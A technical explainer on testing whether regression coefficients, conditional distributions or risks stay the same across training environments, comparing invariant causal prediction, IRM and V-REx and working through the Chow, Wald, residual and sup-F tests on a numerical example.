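# Testing whether model parameters are invariant across training environments

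## Environments, invariant parameters and what learning methods assume

A prediction model takes inputs, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and estimates an outcome, such as kidney function a year later. The training data often come from several sources, such as a dozen hospitals, ten years of records, or a control group and some treated groups. Ordinary training pools all the data and minimises the average error, which is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Since about 2015, a family of methods has kept the sources separate, on the idea that a relation which holds equally well in all of them is more likely to hold in a new one and may also reflect cause and effect. The best-known of these methods are invariant causal prediction (ICP), invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and risk extrapolation, mostly in its variant V-REx.

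These methods all assume that something in the relation between inputs and outcome is the same in every source. One can test this assumption on data, but the test depends on what exactly is supposed to be the same, and the methods differ on this more than their shared vocabulary suggests. A model can satisfy one version of the assumption and fail another on the same data.

### Environments

An environment is a group of observations that share one set of conditions. Econometricians call it a "regime", and machine-learning papers often call it a "domain". Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, gives two examples. In data from ten countries, each country is an environment, and in economic data gathered over time, each block of consecutive dates is one. He separates these observed environments from a much larger collection of unobserved ones, which includes all the other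 countries and all future periods. Predictions have to work in that larger collection, but a test can only use data from the observed environments.

The analyst does not need to know what makes the environments differ. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, the paper that introduced ICP, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) allow an environment to be plain observational data, an experiment on a known variable, a disturbance at an unknown place in the system, or observation under changed surroundings.

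How the data are divided matters. Two random halves of a single dataset follow the same distribution, so every relation is the same in both, and comparing them can't show which relations would hold elsewhere. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) therefore object, in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, to the habit of shuffling data before training. They give the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose makers carefully mixed the digits of different writers and so discarded the information about what is stable from writer to writer.

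Sorting data into environments can also make an invariant relation look as if it varies. Peters and colleagues show that the relation between an outcome and its direct causes stays the same across groups when the data are split on a variable that the outcome does not influence, such as one that precedes it in time. Splitting on a consequence of the outcome may change that relation. If an analyst divides patients by whether they later needed dialysis, the relation between kidney function and its causes will look different in the two groups even though the disease works identically in both.

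### Regression coefficients and tests

A linear regression predicts the outcome Y as a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The weights are called regression coefficients, or slopes. A slope of 0.5 on an input means that the prediction rises by half a unit when that input rises by one unit and the others stay fixed. The residual is the difference between Y and the prediction, and its variance measures how large these differences typically are. With unlimited data, we would know the slopes exactly. Such exact values are called parameters, or population values, and a parameter is invariant when it has the same value in every environment.

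Parameters can only be estimated from real data, and estimates from two hospitals always differ a little, even when the parameters are the same. A hypothesis test assesses whether a difference is too large to be explained by chance. The claim being tested is called the null hypothesis, and in this field it is nearly always that the relation is the same in all environments. The analyst calculates the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true, and rejects the hypothesis if the p-value is below a threshold.

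The level of a test is the rate of false rejections the user accepts, usually 5%. Its size is the rate at which it actually rejects a true hypothesis. Size can exceed level because the calculation relies on approximations such as normally distributed errors or large samples. Power is the rate at which the test rejects a false hypothesis. Peters and colleagues call a test valid at a given level if it falsely rejects at no more than that rate under every distribution for which the hypothesis is true.

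Because invariance is the null hypothesis, a test with little data rarely rejects it, and a relation that varies a good deal can pass. In the gene-knockout data of Peters and colleagues, the activity of a gene named YMR321C has a clearly larger variance in the experiments than in undisturbed observation, so invariance fails when there are no inputs. When the activity of another gene, YPL273W, is added as an input, the test no longer shows a significant difference. They conclude that this input satisfies the assumption "at least approximately", since a non-rejection can't support a stronger conclusion.

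### Why a mechanism should stay fixed

The reason to expect invariance is a view of causation in which each variable has its own mechanism. In a structural equation model, every variable is a function of its direct causes and random noise. An intervention replaces one of these functions, for example by setting a variable to a fixed value. Modularity is the assumption that replacing one function leaves all the others unchanged. The economists who first discussed this property called it autonomy. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) gives the example of a garden hose. Turning it on changes the state of the ground but not how rain wets the ground.

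Modularity implies the invariance of causes, by a proof Bühlmann calls trivial. Given its direct causes, the distribution of Y depends only on the function that produces Y and the distribution of the noise. If the environments change other variables but not this function or the noise distribution, the distribution of Y given its direct causes is the same in every environment. Bühlmann traces this observation to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943. ICP makes the reverse inference, from observed invariance to causes, which is newer and much harder.

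The argument has conditions that a user should check before any test. No environment may act on Y directly. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) states this formally as the assumption that the function for Y and the distribution of its noise are the same in every environment. A hospital that measures kidney function with a different assay violates this assumption. The inputs must also include all the direct causes of Y. Peters and colleagues point out that if some are missing, or if indirect causes take their place, the relation between the inputs and Y may shift even though no mechanism has changed.

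Relations between Y and its effects are not protected in this way. An effect of Y is often an excellent predictor of Y. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) give the example of open umbrellas, which suggest rain, although closing them does not stop it. The best prediction of Y from an effect depends on how much Y varies and how closely the effect follows it, and an environment can change either one without changing the mechanism of Y. In a town where people also carry umbrellas against the sun, a rule learned elsewhere for predicting rain from umbrellas fails. Schölkopf and colleagues conclude more generally that a purely statistical model is accurate only while the experimental conditions stay the same.

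### A running example

A small model makes all this concrete, and its numbers recur in every later section. Write N(0,v) for a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v. The model has one cause X1, the outcome Y and one effect X2:

X1 = N(0,v)

Y = X1 + N(0,1)

X2 = Y + N(0,t), with t = 1

One may think of X1 as exposure to a pollutant, Y as damage to the lung, and X2 as the reading of an instrument that measures the damage with some error. There are two environments. In environment A the exposure has variance v = 1; in environment B it varies more, with v = 4. Nothing else differs. The population regressions of Y on each possible set of inputs are these:

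| Inputs | Slopes in A | Slopes in B | Residual variance in A | Residual variance in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 2 | 5 |
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 | 0.667 | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.833 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With no inputs, the residual is Y itself, whose variance is v + 1. With X1 alone, the regression recovers the mechanism of Y, so the slope and residual variance are the same in both environments, as modularity implies. With X2 alone, the slope is (v + 1)/(v + 1 + t), which is 2/3 in A and 5/6 in B. Measurement error makes up a third of the variance of the readings in A and a sixth in B, so the best prediction gives the readings more weight in B.

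The power to detect a difference between slopes of 0.667 and 0.833 depends on the sample size. With 50 observations in each environment, the estimated difference has a standard error of about 0.085, and a test at the 5% level detects the difference in roughly half of all samples. With 200 observations in each, the test detects it about 97% of the time.

The bottom row of the table may come as a surprise. X2 is an effect of Y, and yet the regression on both inputs is exactly the same in A and B. Given X1 and X2, there are two independent clues to Y: X1, which misses it by noise of variance 1, and X2, which misses it by noise of variance t. The best guess weights them by t/(1 + t) and 1/(1 + t), and v has dropped out. Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, give a general formula for what happens here. In each environment, the vector of best slopes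 equals the causal slopes plus a correction,

best slopes = causal slopes + (E[xxᵀ])⁻¹ E[xε],

where x is the vector of inputs, ε the noise in Y, and E[·] the average over the environment. X1 has no correlation with ε and X2 does, because Y passes its noise on. For the running example the correction comes to (−0.5, +0.5) whatever the value of v, which turns the causal slopes (1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5).

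So {X1, X2} is an invariant set for A and B, meaning that Y has the same conditional distribution given these inputs in both environments. This holds only because neither environment disturbs the instrument. Suppose the instrument ages in a third environment and t rises to 4. The best slopes there are 0.8 and 0.2, and a model that keeps the old slopes of 0.5 and 0.5 has a mean squared error of 1.25, against 1 for a model that uses X1 alone. Spurious invariance is stability that holds in the training environments but fails in other environments of interest.

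Patel works out exactly when it can occur. Under modularity, every set that contains all direct causes of Y and none of its direct or indirect effects is invariant. There is usually more than one such set, because adding an irrelevant variable that Y does not influence leaves the set invariant. For these to be the only invariant sets, any set that lacks a direct cause or includes an effect must not be invariant across the environments. This is normally the case if each direct cause shifts in some environment, in a way that does not cancel out, and some environment disturbs the path from Y to each effect. Environments A and B shift the cause but do not disturb the path to X2.

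### Four meanings of "the same"

"The relation is the same in every environment" can stand for at least four hypotheses.

*Equal coefficients* means that the best linear predictor of Y from a given set of inputs has the same slopes and constant in every environment.

*Equal conditional mean*, or invariance in the mean, means that the average of Y among cases with the same inputs is the same in every environment. This average need not be a linear function of the inputs.

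*Equal conditional distribution* extends this to everything about Y given the inputs, including its spread and its extremes.

*Equal risk* means that one particular predictor has the same average loss everywhere, where the loss might be the squared error.

Equal conditional distributions imply equal conditional means. Equal conditional means imply equal coefficients if the true relation is linear, but not necessarily otherwise. Suppose Y is X² plus noise in two environments, and X is normal with variance 1 in both, but with mean 0 in one and mean 1 in the other. The best-fitting straight line has slope 0 in the first environment and slope 2 in the second, although the conditional distribution of Y given X is the same in both. A test for equal coefficients would reject here because the linear model has the wrong shape. Equal coefficients don't imply equal conditional means either, since a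 U-shaped relation in one environment and a flat one in another can have the same best-fitting line.

Unlike the other conditions, equal risk applies to a predictor and doesn't directly constrain the conditional distribution. In the running example, the prediction "Y equals X2" errs only by the instrument's noise, so its risk is 1 in both A and B, but it isn't the best prediction from X2 in either environment. Any weights on X1 and X2 that add up to 1 give equal risk in A and B, because the influence of v cancels. An equal conditional distribution doesn't guarantee equal risk either. If Y is noisier at high exposure, an environment with more high exposures will have a larger error even under the true law.

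A test can also compare other features of the distribution. Fu and Jiang (2026), in *Invariant quantile regression for heterogeneous environments*, require a stable conditional quantile, such as the value that 90% of outcomes stay below. They argue that a cause may affect the extremes while barely changing the average, and cite work on stock returns and trading volume in which causal effects appeared only away from the mean. In a test that compares distributions using a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two values, the choice of kernel can determine which features are compared, which is easy to miss. Patel notes that a linear kernel on Y reduces the comparison to conditional means, while richer kernels such as the Gaussian compare whole distributions.

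Any comparison of conditional means or distributions also requires overlap, meaning that the inputs take the same values in different environments. If one hospital treats only children and another only adults, it is impossible to tell from their data whether the relation at age 40 is the same in both. A linear model will still produce a slope for each hospital, but comparing the slopes assumes that the relation stays linear at ages where there are no observations.

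### What ICP, IRM and V-REx assume

ICP assumes equal conditional distributions. In the linear version of Peters and colleagues, there is a vector of coefficients γ such that in every environment

Y = constant + Xγ + ε,

where ε is independent of the inputs with non-zero coefficients and has the same distribution everywhere. The null hypothesis for a set S is that some such γ exists with non-zero entries only in S. The procedure tests this for every set and reports the variables common to all the sets it accepts, which for A and B with ample data means X1. Their two practical tests check somewhat less than the full hypothesis. One looks for equal coefficients and equal residual variance, the other for residuals with equal mean and equal variance. A change in the shape of the noise that left mean and variance alone would be hard for either to catch.

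IRM dispenses with lists of variables, which are of little use when the inputs are pixels. It looks for a representation Φ, a function that turns the raw inputs into features, and a predictor w that acts on those features. With Rᵉ for the risk in environment e, Arjovsky and colleagues pose a two-level problem:

minimise over Φ and w the sum over e of Rᵉ(w∘Φ), subject to: w minimises Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) over all predictors w̄, in every environment e.

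The outer objective is accuracy, and the constraint is invariance, meaning that the shared predictor must be optimal in every environment, given the features. For squared error, the best predictor is the conditional mean, so the constraint requires the conditional mean of Y given Φ to be equal across environments at feature values that occur in all of them. Fan and colleagues base their least-squares method on the same weaker condition.

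For classification, the strength of IRM's constraint depends on the loss. Lopez-Paz (2026) observes in *Against All Likelihood* that with the cross-entropy loss, which scores predicted probabilities, and no restriction on w, the constraint makes Y independent of the environment given the features. This is the full ICP condition, applied to features. For a loss that counts wrong labels, *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) derives only that the probability of Y = 1 crosses one half at the same feature values in every environment. The same features could then give a probability of 0.6 in one hospital and 0.9 in another, since the best label is the same in both.

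The two-level problem is hard to solve, because every constraint contains an optimisation of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose a practical form, IRMv1. It lets Φ produce the prediction itself, multiplies it by a dummy predictor w fixed at 1, and penalises the squared slope of the risk at that point:

minimise over Φ the sum over e of [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1‖² ].

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to w, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If scaling all predictions up or down would lower the risk in some environment, the gradient for that environment is not zero and the penalty is positive. For squared error the gradient is −2 times the average of Φ(Y − Φ), so the penalty is zero when the errors are uncorrelated with the predictions.

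In the running example, the prediction "Y equals X1" has gradient 0 in both environments. Training on X2 alone, with equal amounts of data pooled from A and B, gives a slope of 0.778. The resulting predictor has a gradient of +0.52 in A, where its predictions are too large, and −0.52 in B, where they are too small, so each environment adds 0.27 to the penalty. A zero gradient in this single direction is a much weaker condition than the original constraint, which is one reason a non-invariant predictor can go unpenalized.

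V-REx assumes equal risk. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, add the variance of the risks to the ordinary objective:

minimise β · Var(R¹, …, Rᵐ) + the sum of R¹, …, Rᵐ,

where m is the number of environments. At β = 0 this is pooled training, and as β grows the method cares only about making the risks equal, even at the price of a larger error in the easiest environment. The paper has a theorem to justify so loose a criterion. It supposes a linear model with all causes of Y among the inputs, environments that intervene only on the inputs, and noise in Y that is equally large at all input values. If there are three distinct interventions on each input, then only the causal coefficients give equal risk in all of them. Three is the number because any other set of coefficients would have to satisfy a quadratic equation in the value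 of the intervention, and a quadratic has at most two solutions.

Environments A and B fall far short of this, so the invariance penalties do not change the learned predictor. Among the predictors with equal risk across the two environments, V-REx selects the one with the smallest risk, which is the average of X1 and X2. Pooled training selects the same average because its error of 0.5 is half that of X1. IRM selects it too, because it is also the conditional mean in both environments.

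### When the noise in the outcome differs

So far the four hypotheses have agreed about the cause: the regression on X1 satisfies every one of them in A and B. Arjovsky and colleagues open their paper with an example in which they come apart. It has the same arrows as the running example, but the environments change the noise in Y along with the variance of the cause:

X1 = N(0,σ²)

Y = X1 + N(0,σ²)

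X2 = Y + N(0,1)

The variance σ² is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. The table lists the slopes for the two inputs in the order X1, X2.

| Inputs | Slopes, σ² = 10 | Slopes, σ² = 20 | Residual variance, σ² = 10 | Residual variance, σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 20 | 40 |
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| X2 | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.909 | 0.952 |

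In both environments, the slope on the cause, X1, is 1 and the mean of Y given X1 is X1. The only sets of inputs that give invariant coefficients and means are X1 alone and the empty set, which gives no information about Y. But the conditional distribution of Y given X1 has twice the variance in the noisier environment, so the risk of the causal predictor also doubles. The conditional median of Y is X1 in both environments, but the 90th percentile is X1 + 4.1 in the less noisy environment and X1 + 5.7 in the noisier one.

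Given enough data, ICP rejects the causal model {X1}. It also rejects every other set, since no row of the table has both equal slopes and equal residual variances. These rejections are correct because the hypothesis that ICP tests is false here. The rejection of {X1} is not evidence against X1 being the cause of Y.

V-REx does worse because its objective favours predicting Y from its effect, X2, over predicting it from its cause. The causal predictor has risks of 10 and 20, which sum to 30 and have a variance of 25. The prediction "Y equals X2" errs only by the noise in X2, so its risk is 1 in each environment, with a sum of 2 and a variance of 0. It scores better on both parts of the objective, and a larger β increases its advantage. It is the only linear predictor without a constant whose risk does not depend on σ². It is also dangerous, because if a new environment sets X2 to a million,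 as Arjovsky and colleagues imagine, it will predict that Y is a million too.

Krueger and colleagues derive the same failure algebraically and observe it in their experiments. They reused the simulations from the IRM paper, with ten causes and ten effects, and measured the squared error of the estimated weights. IRM and V-REx both recovered the weights almost exactly in the simplest set-up when the noise in the effects varied between environments, with errors below 0.01. When the noise in the outcome varied, the error on the weights of the effects was 0.10 for IRM and 19.2 for V-REx. Krueger and colleagues tried to correct for the different noise levels by subtracting each environment's outcome variance from its risk, but this did not work.

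IRMv1 works well on this example if λ is large enough. Only two linear predictors, X1 and the constant 0, have a gradient of zero in both environments, and X1 has the smaller error. The predictor X2 has a gradient of 2 in each environment, so its total penalty is 8λ and its score is 2 + 8λ. The causal predictor, X1, has no penalty and a total risk of 30, so it scores better than X2 only when λ exceeds 3.5.

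Researchers disagree about which assumption is reasonable. Arjovsky and colleagues hold that noise levels vary in real problems without changing the best prediction rule, so a method should tolerate this variation. Krueger and colleagues reply that it is not overly restrictive to rule out interventions on Y, including changes to its noise. Arjovsky and colleagues seem to be right about the facts, because hospitals with older equipment or sicker patients will naturally produce noisier outcomes.

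Whether a change in noise variance matters depends on how the model is used. If the noise variance doubles, someone who needs only the average outcome is unaffected, but someone who reports a 95% prediction interval will report one that is too narrow. An interval that is correct at σ² = 10 extends 6.2 units to either side of the prediction, and at σ² = 20 it contains the true outcome only about 83% of the time. For that user, the rejection by ICP is a useful warning. The faster of the two tests by Peters and colleagues computes separate p-values for the means and the variances of the residuals, so a user can check which of them caused the rejection, without further testing, before giving up on the model.

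## Testing whether coefficients are equal in known environments

Equal coefficients is the easiest of the four hypotheses to test. Econometricians have had tests for it since 1960, and any regression program can do most of the arithmetic. But the tests make different assumptions about the noise and are sensitive to different kinds of change. On the same sample of a hundred patients, the tests below give p-values from 0.02 to 1.

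### The Chow F test

Chow (1960), in *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*, developed a test of whether additional observations belong to a previously estimated regression. According to Whitby (2013), in *Asymptotic analysis of the 1-step recursive Chow test (and variants)*, Chow wanted to know, among other things, whether Americans' consumption patterns were still the same as before the Second World War.

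The test compares two ways of fitting the same data. A pooled fit forces one set of coefficients on both environments, while separate fits give each environment its own. The residual sum of squares (RSS) adds up the squared residuals of a fit. It can never be smaller for the pooled fit than for the separate fits together, and the test measures whether it is larger by more than chance would explain:

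F = [ (RSS_pooled − RSS_A − RSS_B) / k ] ÷ [ (RSS_A + RSS_B) / (n_A + n_B − 2k) ]

Here k is the number of coefficients, including the constant, and n_A and n_B are the numbers of observations in the two environments. If the coefficients are equal and the noise is normal with the same variance in both environments, this ratio follows an F distribution with k and n_A + n_B − 2k degrees of freedom. The first is the number of restrictions tested, and the second is the total number of observations minus the 2k coefficients estimated in the separate fits. Under the null hypothesis, the numerator and denominator both estimate the noise variance, so F tends to be near 1.

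Take the running example and predict lung damage Y from the instrument reading X2, with 50 patients from each environment. Suppose that X2 and Y both happen to average zero in each group, and that the squared readings add up to 150 in A and 300 in B. The separate fits give these results:

| | Slope on X2 | Residual sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.65 | 32 |
| B alone | 0.85 | 40 |
| A and B pooled | 0.783 | 76 |

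Forcing a common line on the two groups costs 76 − 32 − 40 = 4 units. With k = 2,

F = (4/2) ÷ (72/96) = 2 ÷ 0.75 = 2.67.

The 5% threshold for 2 and 96 degrees of freedom is 3.09, and the p-value is 0.07, so the test does not reject the hypothesis of equal coefficients. The population slopes do differ, however (0.667 and 0.833).

Chow also covers tests on a subset of the coefficients. Testing only the slope and letting the constants differ means dividing the same 4 units by 1, which gives F = 5.33 against a threshold of 3.94, with a p-value of 0.02. The constants are equal in this sample, so including them in the test used up a degree of freedom and added no evidence. An analyst can't run both tests and keep the preferred result. ICP requires the constants to be equal too, so its users should test both coefficients together. Someone who cares only about the effect of an input may let the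 constants differ.

A single regression on the pooled data can also produce the same F. In *Computing the Chow statistic*, a help page for the statistics program Stata, Gould pools the data and adds a variable that equals 1 in the second group and 0 in the first, along with its product with each input. The coefficients on these added terms are the differences between the groups' coefficients, and a joint test that they are all zero reproduces the Chow statistic exactly. This version is more useful in practice because it also shows which coefficients differ. In Gould's simulated data, with two inputs and 180 observations, the joint test gives F = 5.01 and a p-value of 0.002. Most of the evidence comes from the first input (p = 0.015), while the constants are not significantly different (p = 0.48).

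Gould deliberately made the noise very unequal, with a residual variance of 4.1 in the group of 100 and 61.6 in the group of 80. The Chow test replaces both with a single average of 29.6. For the first input, the slopes are 3.59 and −2.86, and the average variance implies a standard error of 2.62 for their difference. Combining the standard errors that Gould prints for the two separate regressions gives 2.91 instead, which raises the p-value from 0.015 to 0.027. Averaging makes the difference look more certain than it is because the smaller group is noisier. If the larger group were noisier, averaging would make the difference look less certain than it is. Gould describes the Chow test as a joint test of equal coefficients and equal variances, though a weak one for the variances. It is safer to treat equal variance as an assumption, since an analyst can't tell from a rejection whether the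 coefficients or the variances differ.

For m environments, the formula adds the sums of squares from all m separate fits, and the degrees of freedom become (m − 1)k and n − mk, where n is the total number of observations.

### Predicting one environment from the others

The F test needs enough data to fit a regression in every environment. A hospital that has just joined a study may have contributed only three patients, fewer than the number of coefficients. Statisticians already had the prediction interval for a single new observation and another method for groups larger than the number of coefficients. According to Whitby, Chow contributed a method for group sizes in between and put all three cases in one framework. The resulting predictive test works for a new environment of any size.

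ICP uses this test as its Method I. For a given set of inputs, Peters and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Leave out environment e and fit the regression on all the others together.
2. Predict the outcomes in e, and collect the prediction errors in a vector D.
3. Scale the errors by their covariance and compute F = DᵀΣ⁻¹D / (σ̂² nₑ), where σ̂² is the residual variance of the fit on the other environments.
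4. Compare the result with an F distribution that has nₑ and n₋ₑ − k degrees of freedom, where n₋ₑ is the number of observations outside e.
5. Repeat for every environment, and reject the set if any p-value is below the level divided by the number of environments.

The scaling in step 3 accounts for both the noise in the new outcome and the error in the fitted line. The matrix Σ is the identity, which represents the noise, plus Xₑ(XᵀX)⁻¹Xₑᵀ, which represents the error in the line. Here Xₑ holds the inputs in e, and X holds those in the other environments. Suppose the line fitted in A predicts 1.95 for a patient from B whose reading is 3. The scaling factor is 1 + 1/50 + 9/150 = 1.08, so the prediction error has an estimated variance of 1.08 × 0.667 = 0.72. If the patient's true damage is 3.75, then F = 1.8²/0.72 = 4.5, above the threshold of 4.04. For several patients, Σ also has off-diagonal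 entries, because an error in the line shifts the predictions for similar patients in the same direction.

The division in step 5 corrects for running one test per environment, since each test could reject a true hypothesis by chance. With ten environments and a threshold of 0.5% for each, the total probability of false rejection is at most 5%.

Peters and colleagues warn that inverting Σ, which has a row for every observation in e, may be too slow when there are many sets to search, and they suggest working with a random subsample of a few hundred observations. There is a way around this. Whitby writes the predictive test in terms of residual sums of squares:

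F = [ (RSS_all − RSS_others) / nₑ ] ÷ [ RSS_others / (n₋ₑ − k) ]

This is algebraically the same number, and it takes two ordinary regressions and no large matrix.

With the hundred patients, fitting on A and predicting B gives (76 − 32)/50 ÷ (32/48) = 1.32, with a p-value of 0.17. Fitting on B and predicting A gives 0.86, with a p-value of 0.69. Neither p-value is near the 0.025 required to reject. Of the 44 in the first numerator, 40 come from the scatter of B's patients around their own best line and only 4 from the difference between the two lines. Method I therefore largely compares noise levels, with the change in coefficients also contributing to the statistic. If everything else in this sample stayed the same, Method I would reject only if the slopes differed by 0.43, whereas the Chow F test on both coefficients would reject at a difference of 0.22.

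The test is deliberately sensitive to noise, since ICP's hypothesis includes equal residual variance. In the IRM paper's example, the noise variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. With 50 observations per environment, fitting on the quieter environment and predicting the noisier one rejects the causal model in about two samples out of three. The comparison has to be made in both directions because the test rejects only when the statistic is large. When the environment being predicted has less noise, the statistic is smaller, and only the reverse comparison can detect the change.

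With three or more environments, the fit on "the others" pools several environments. If these differ from one another, the pooled fit has a large residual variance, which hides a discrepancy in the environment being tested. Method I also relies more heavily on normal errors than the F test does, because its numerator consists almost entirely of individual squared errors, whose distribution is not smoothed by averaging.

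### The Wald test for several environments

An analyst who wants to compare coefficients without assuming equal noise can use a Wald test. It takes the coefficient estimates bₑ from each environment along with their own estimated covariance matrix Vₑ, forms a common value, and adds up the squared distances from it:

b̄ = (Σ Vₑ⁻¹)⁻¹ Σ Vₑ⁻¹bₑ

W = Σ (bₑ − b̄)ᵀ Vₑ⁻¹ (bₑ − b̄)

Both sums run over the environments. The common value gives more weight to precise estimates, and W measures each deviation in units of that environment's uncertainty. If the coefficients are equal and the samples are large, W follows a chi-squared distribution with (m − 1)k degrees of freedom, which is the number of estimates, mk, minus the k coefficients in the common value. With a single coefficient, W is Cochran's Q, which medical researchers use to judge whether several clinical trials have consistent results.

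For the slope on X2 in the hundred patients, the estimated variances are 0.667/150 = 0.0044 in A and 0.833/300 = 0.0028 in B. With two environments, W reduces to the squared difference over the sum of the variances, 0.2²/0.0072 = 5.54. The threshold for one degree of freedom is 3.84, and the p-value is 0.02.

In a third environment, C, the instrument has aged (t = 4), the exposure varies as it does in A, and the population slope on X2 is 0.333. If 50 patients there give an estimate of 0.35 with a variance of 0.0044, adding C lowers the common slope to 0.656 and raises W to 34.6, far above the threshold of 5.99 for two degrees of freedom. C contributes 21.0 of this total, B contributes 13.6 and A almost nothing. A contributes so little because its estimate happens to lie close to the weighted average, which does not make A normal and the other two odd. To find out which environments differ,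 one should compare them in pairs. Adding C also shows that the invariance of {X1, X2} was spurious.

The Wald test needs only estimates and their covariances, which hospitals can exchange without sharing patient records. Kabus, Kordtomeikel and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting associations between clinical variables from LLMs via comparison questions across populations*, use it where no records exist. They ask a language model which of two invented patients is more like a third, derive correlations between clinical measurements from the answers, and repeat this for three populations described in the prompt. They then compute regression slopes for each population from the correlations, and the Wald statistic W from the slopes.

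This approach derives slopes from correlations, so they are standardised and give the change in Y in standard deviations per standard deviation of the input. Standardised slopes can differ between environments even when the mechanism is the same. In the running example, the slope on X1 is 1 in both environments, but the standardised slope is 0.71 in A and 0.89 in B, because exposure accounts for more of the variation in Y in B. Kabus and colleagues specify their populations by the means of the variables, and a shift in means alone would not change the standardised slopes. If the spread changes too, a Wald test on these slopes will reject the true cause given enough data.

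The Wald test allows noise levels to differ between environments and, with a robust covariance estimate, allows noise to depend on the inputs. In the IRM paper's example, it accepts the causal model that Method I rejects, which suits a user who needs only invariance in the mean. The test needs large samples because in small ones it rejects true hypotheses too often.

### Comparing the residuals of one pooled fit

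ICP's Method II, which is quicker, fits a single regression to all the data and then compares its residuals between environments. For each environment, a t-test compares the mean residual inside it with the mean outside it, and an F-test compares the variances. The final p-value is the smallest p-value from all these tests multiplied by twice the number of environments. Peters and colleagues call the method approximate because it treats the pooled coefficients as if they were exact. It extends easily to logistic and nonlinear models because it needs only residuals.

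Nguyen and Sabuncu (2024), in *Efficient Identification of Direct Causal Parents via Invariance and Minimum Error Testing*, report that researchers usually run this version because it is fast. Their variant replaces the F-test with Levene's test, which depends less on normal errors. Their pseudocode omits the correction for the number of environments. This is harmless in their simulations, which have only two environments and therefore make the same comparison twice, but with ten environments it would produce far too many false rejections.

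The residual test is faster than comparing slopes directly, but it has considerably less power. In the hundred patients, the residuals from the pooled line have mean zero in both environments, and variances of 0.71 in A and 0.84 in B. The p-value for the variances is 0.54, so the final p-value, after doubling and capping at 1, is 1. The residual test therefore misses the difference in slopes that the Wald test detected with a p-value of 0.02. To detect the true difference between A and B in 80% of samples, a direct comparison of slopes needs about 100 patients per environment, whereas the residual test needs about 1,000.

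In some cases no amount of data helps. Let X and N be independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and take equally many observations from two environments:

Environment 1: Y = 2X + N

Environment 2: Y = −X + N

The effect of X has opposite signs in the two environments. The pooled regression has a slope of 0.5, which leaves residuals of 1.5X + N in the first environment and −1.5X + N in the second. Both have mean 0 and variance 2.25 + 1 = 3.25, so the residual test accepts X as an invariant set. If X is symmetric around zero, as a normal variable with mean 0 is, the two sets of residuals have the same distribution, so comparing entire distributions instead of using the t-test and F-test would not detect the difference either.

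This example is a variant of one in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen, 2017), which uses noise of 0.3N in the second environment. The residual variances in that version are 3.25 and 2.34, and a variance test would detect the difference in a large enough sample. The variant here uses equal noise, which makes the cancellation complete.

To remedy this, Heinze-Deml and colleagues propose testing within each environment whether the residuals are uncorrelated with the input. Here the correlation is +0.83 in one environment and −0.83 in the other, and twenty observations from each are more than enough to detect it. IRMv1 would also penalise the pooled predictor 0.5X, since its gradient is −1.5 in the first environment and +1.5 in the second. A linear model hardly needs this check, because the Chow and Wald tests compare the slopes directly;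 with 50 observations from each environment, the Chow statistic would be above 100. The check is more useful for a flexible model, which has residuals but no short list of coefficients to compare.

Such a cancellation requires the environments to be balanced. With three times as many observations from the first environment, the pooled slope moves to 1.25 and the residual variances become 1.56 and 6.06. If the samples are equal again but X has mean 2 in the second environment instead of 0, the mean residuals are +0.75 and −0.75. So the residual test is weakest when the environments have similar sizes and similar inputs. Exact cancellation is rare, but partial cancellation is normal because a pooled fit always compromises between the environments. In Nguyen and Sabuncu's simulations, the accuracy of their search methods varied widely when an intervention weakened the links between variables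 instead of cutting them. They suggest that the residual test lacked the power to detect such changes.

The harm from wrongly accepting a set of variables depends on how the test is used. ICP reports only the variables common to all accepted sets, so wrongly accepting another set can shorten its list of causes but cannot add a false one. An analyst who uses the residual test to certify that a model is safe to use elsewhere doesn't have this protection, and would approve a predictor whose slope has the wrong sign in half of the data.

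### When the boundary between environments is unknown

When the environments are periods of time and the date of the change is known, existing tests suffice. Stata's *estat sbknown* command, for example, runs a Wald test for a break at a given date, or a joint test for breaks at several dates. But the date may be unknown, as when a hospital recalibrates an instrument without recording when. An analyst could guess the date, perhaps the middle of the series, and Whitby notes that this can work moderately well if the break is close to the guess. It is invalid to plot the data, pick the date where the relation seems to change, and run an ordinary Chow test there, because the analyst has in effect run many tests and reported the largest result.

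The sup-F test does the same thing openly. It computes the Chow or Wald statistic for every candidate date, leaving out the dates near both ends, where one of the two periods would be too short to fit, and takes the maximum. This maximum does not follow an F or chi-squared distribution even in large samples and needs critical values of its own. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, a correction to a table from 1993, gives values obtained by simulation. They apply to the Wald form of the statistic, which is k times F. These are the 5% values:

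| Dates searched | One coefficient | Two coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| one date, fixed in advance | 3.84 | 5.99 |
| middle 10% of the series | 5.65 | 8.25 |
| middle 70% | 8.68 | 11.72 |
| middle 90% | 9.71 | 12.80 |

Someone who searches the middle 70% of a series for a change in one coefficient and then applies the usual 5% critical value of 3.84 will find a break in roughly 43% of long series that have none.

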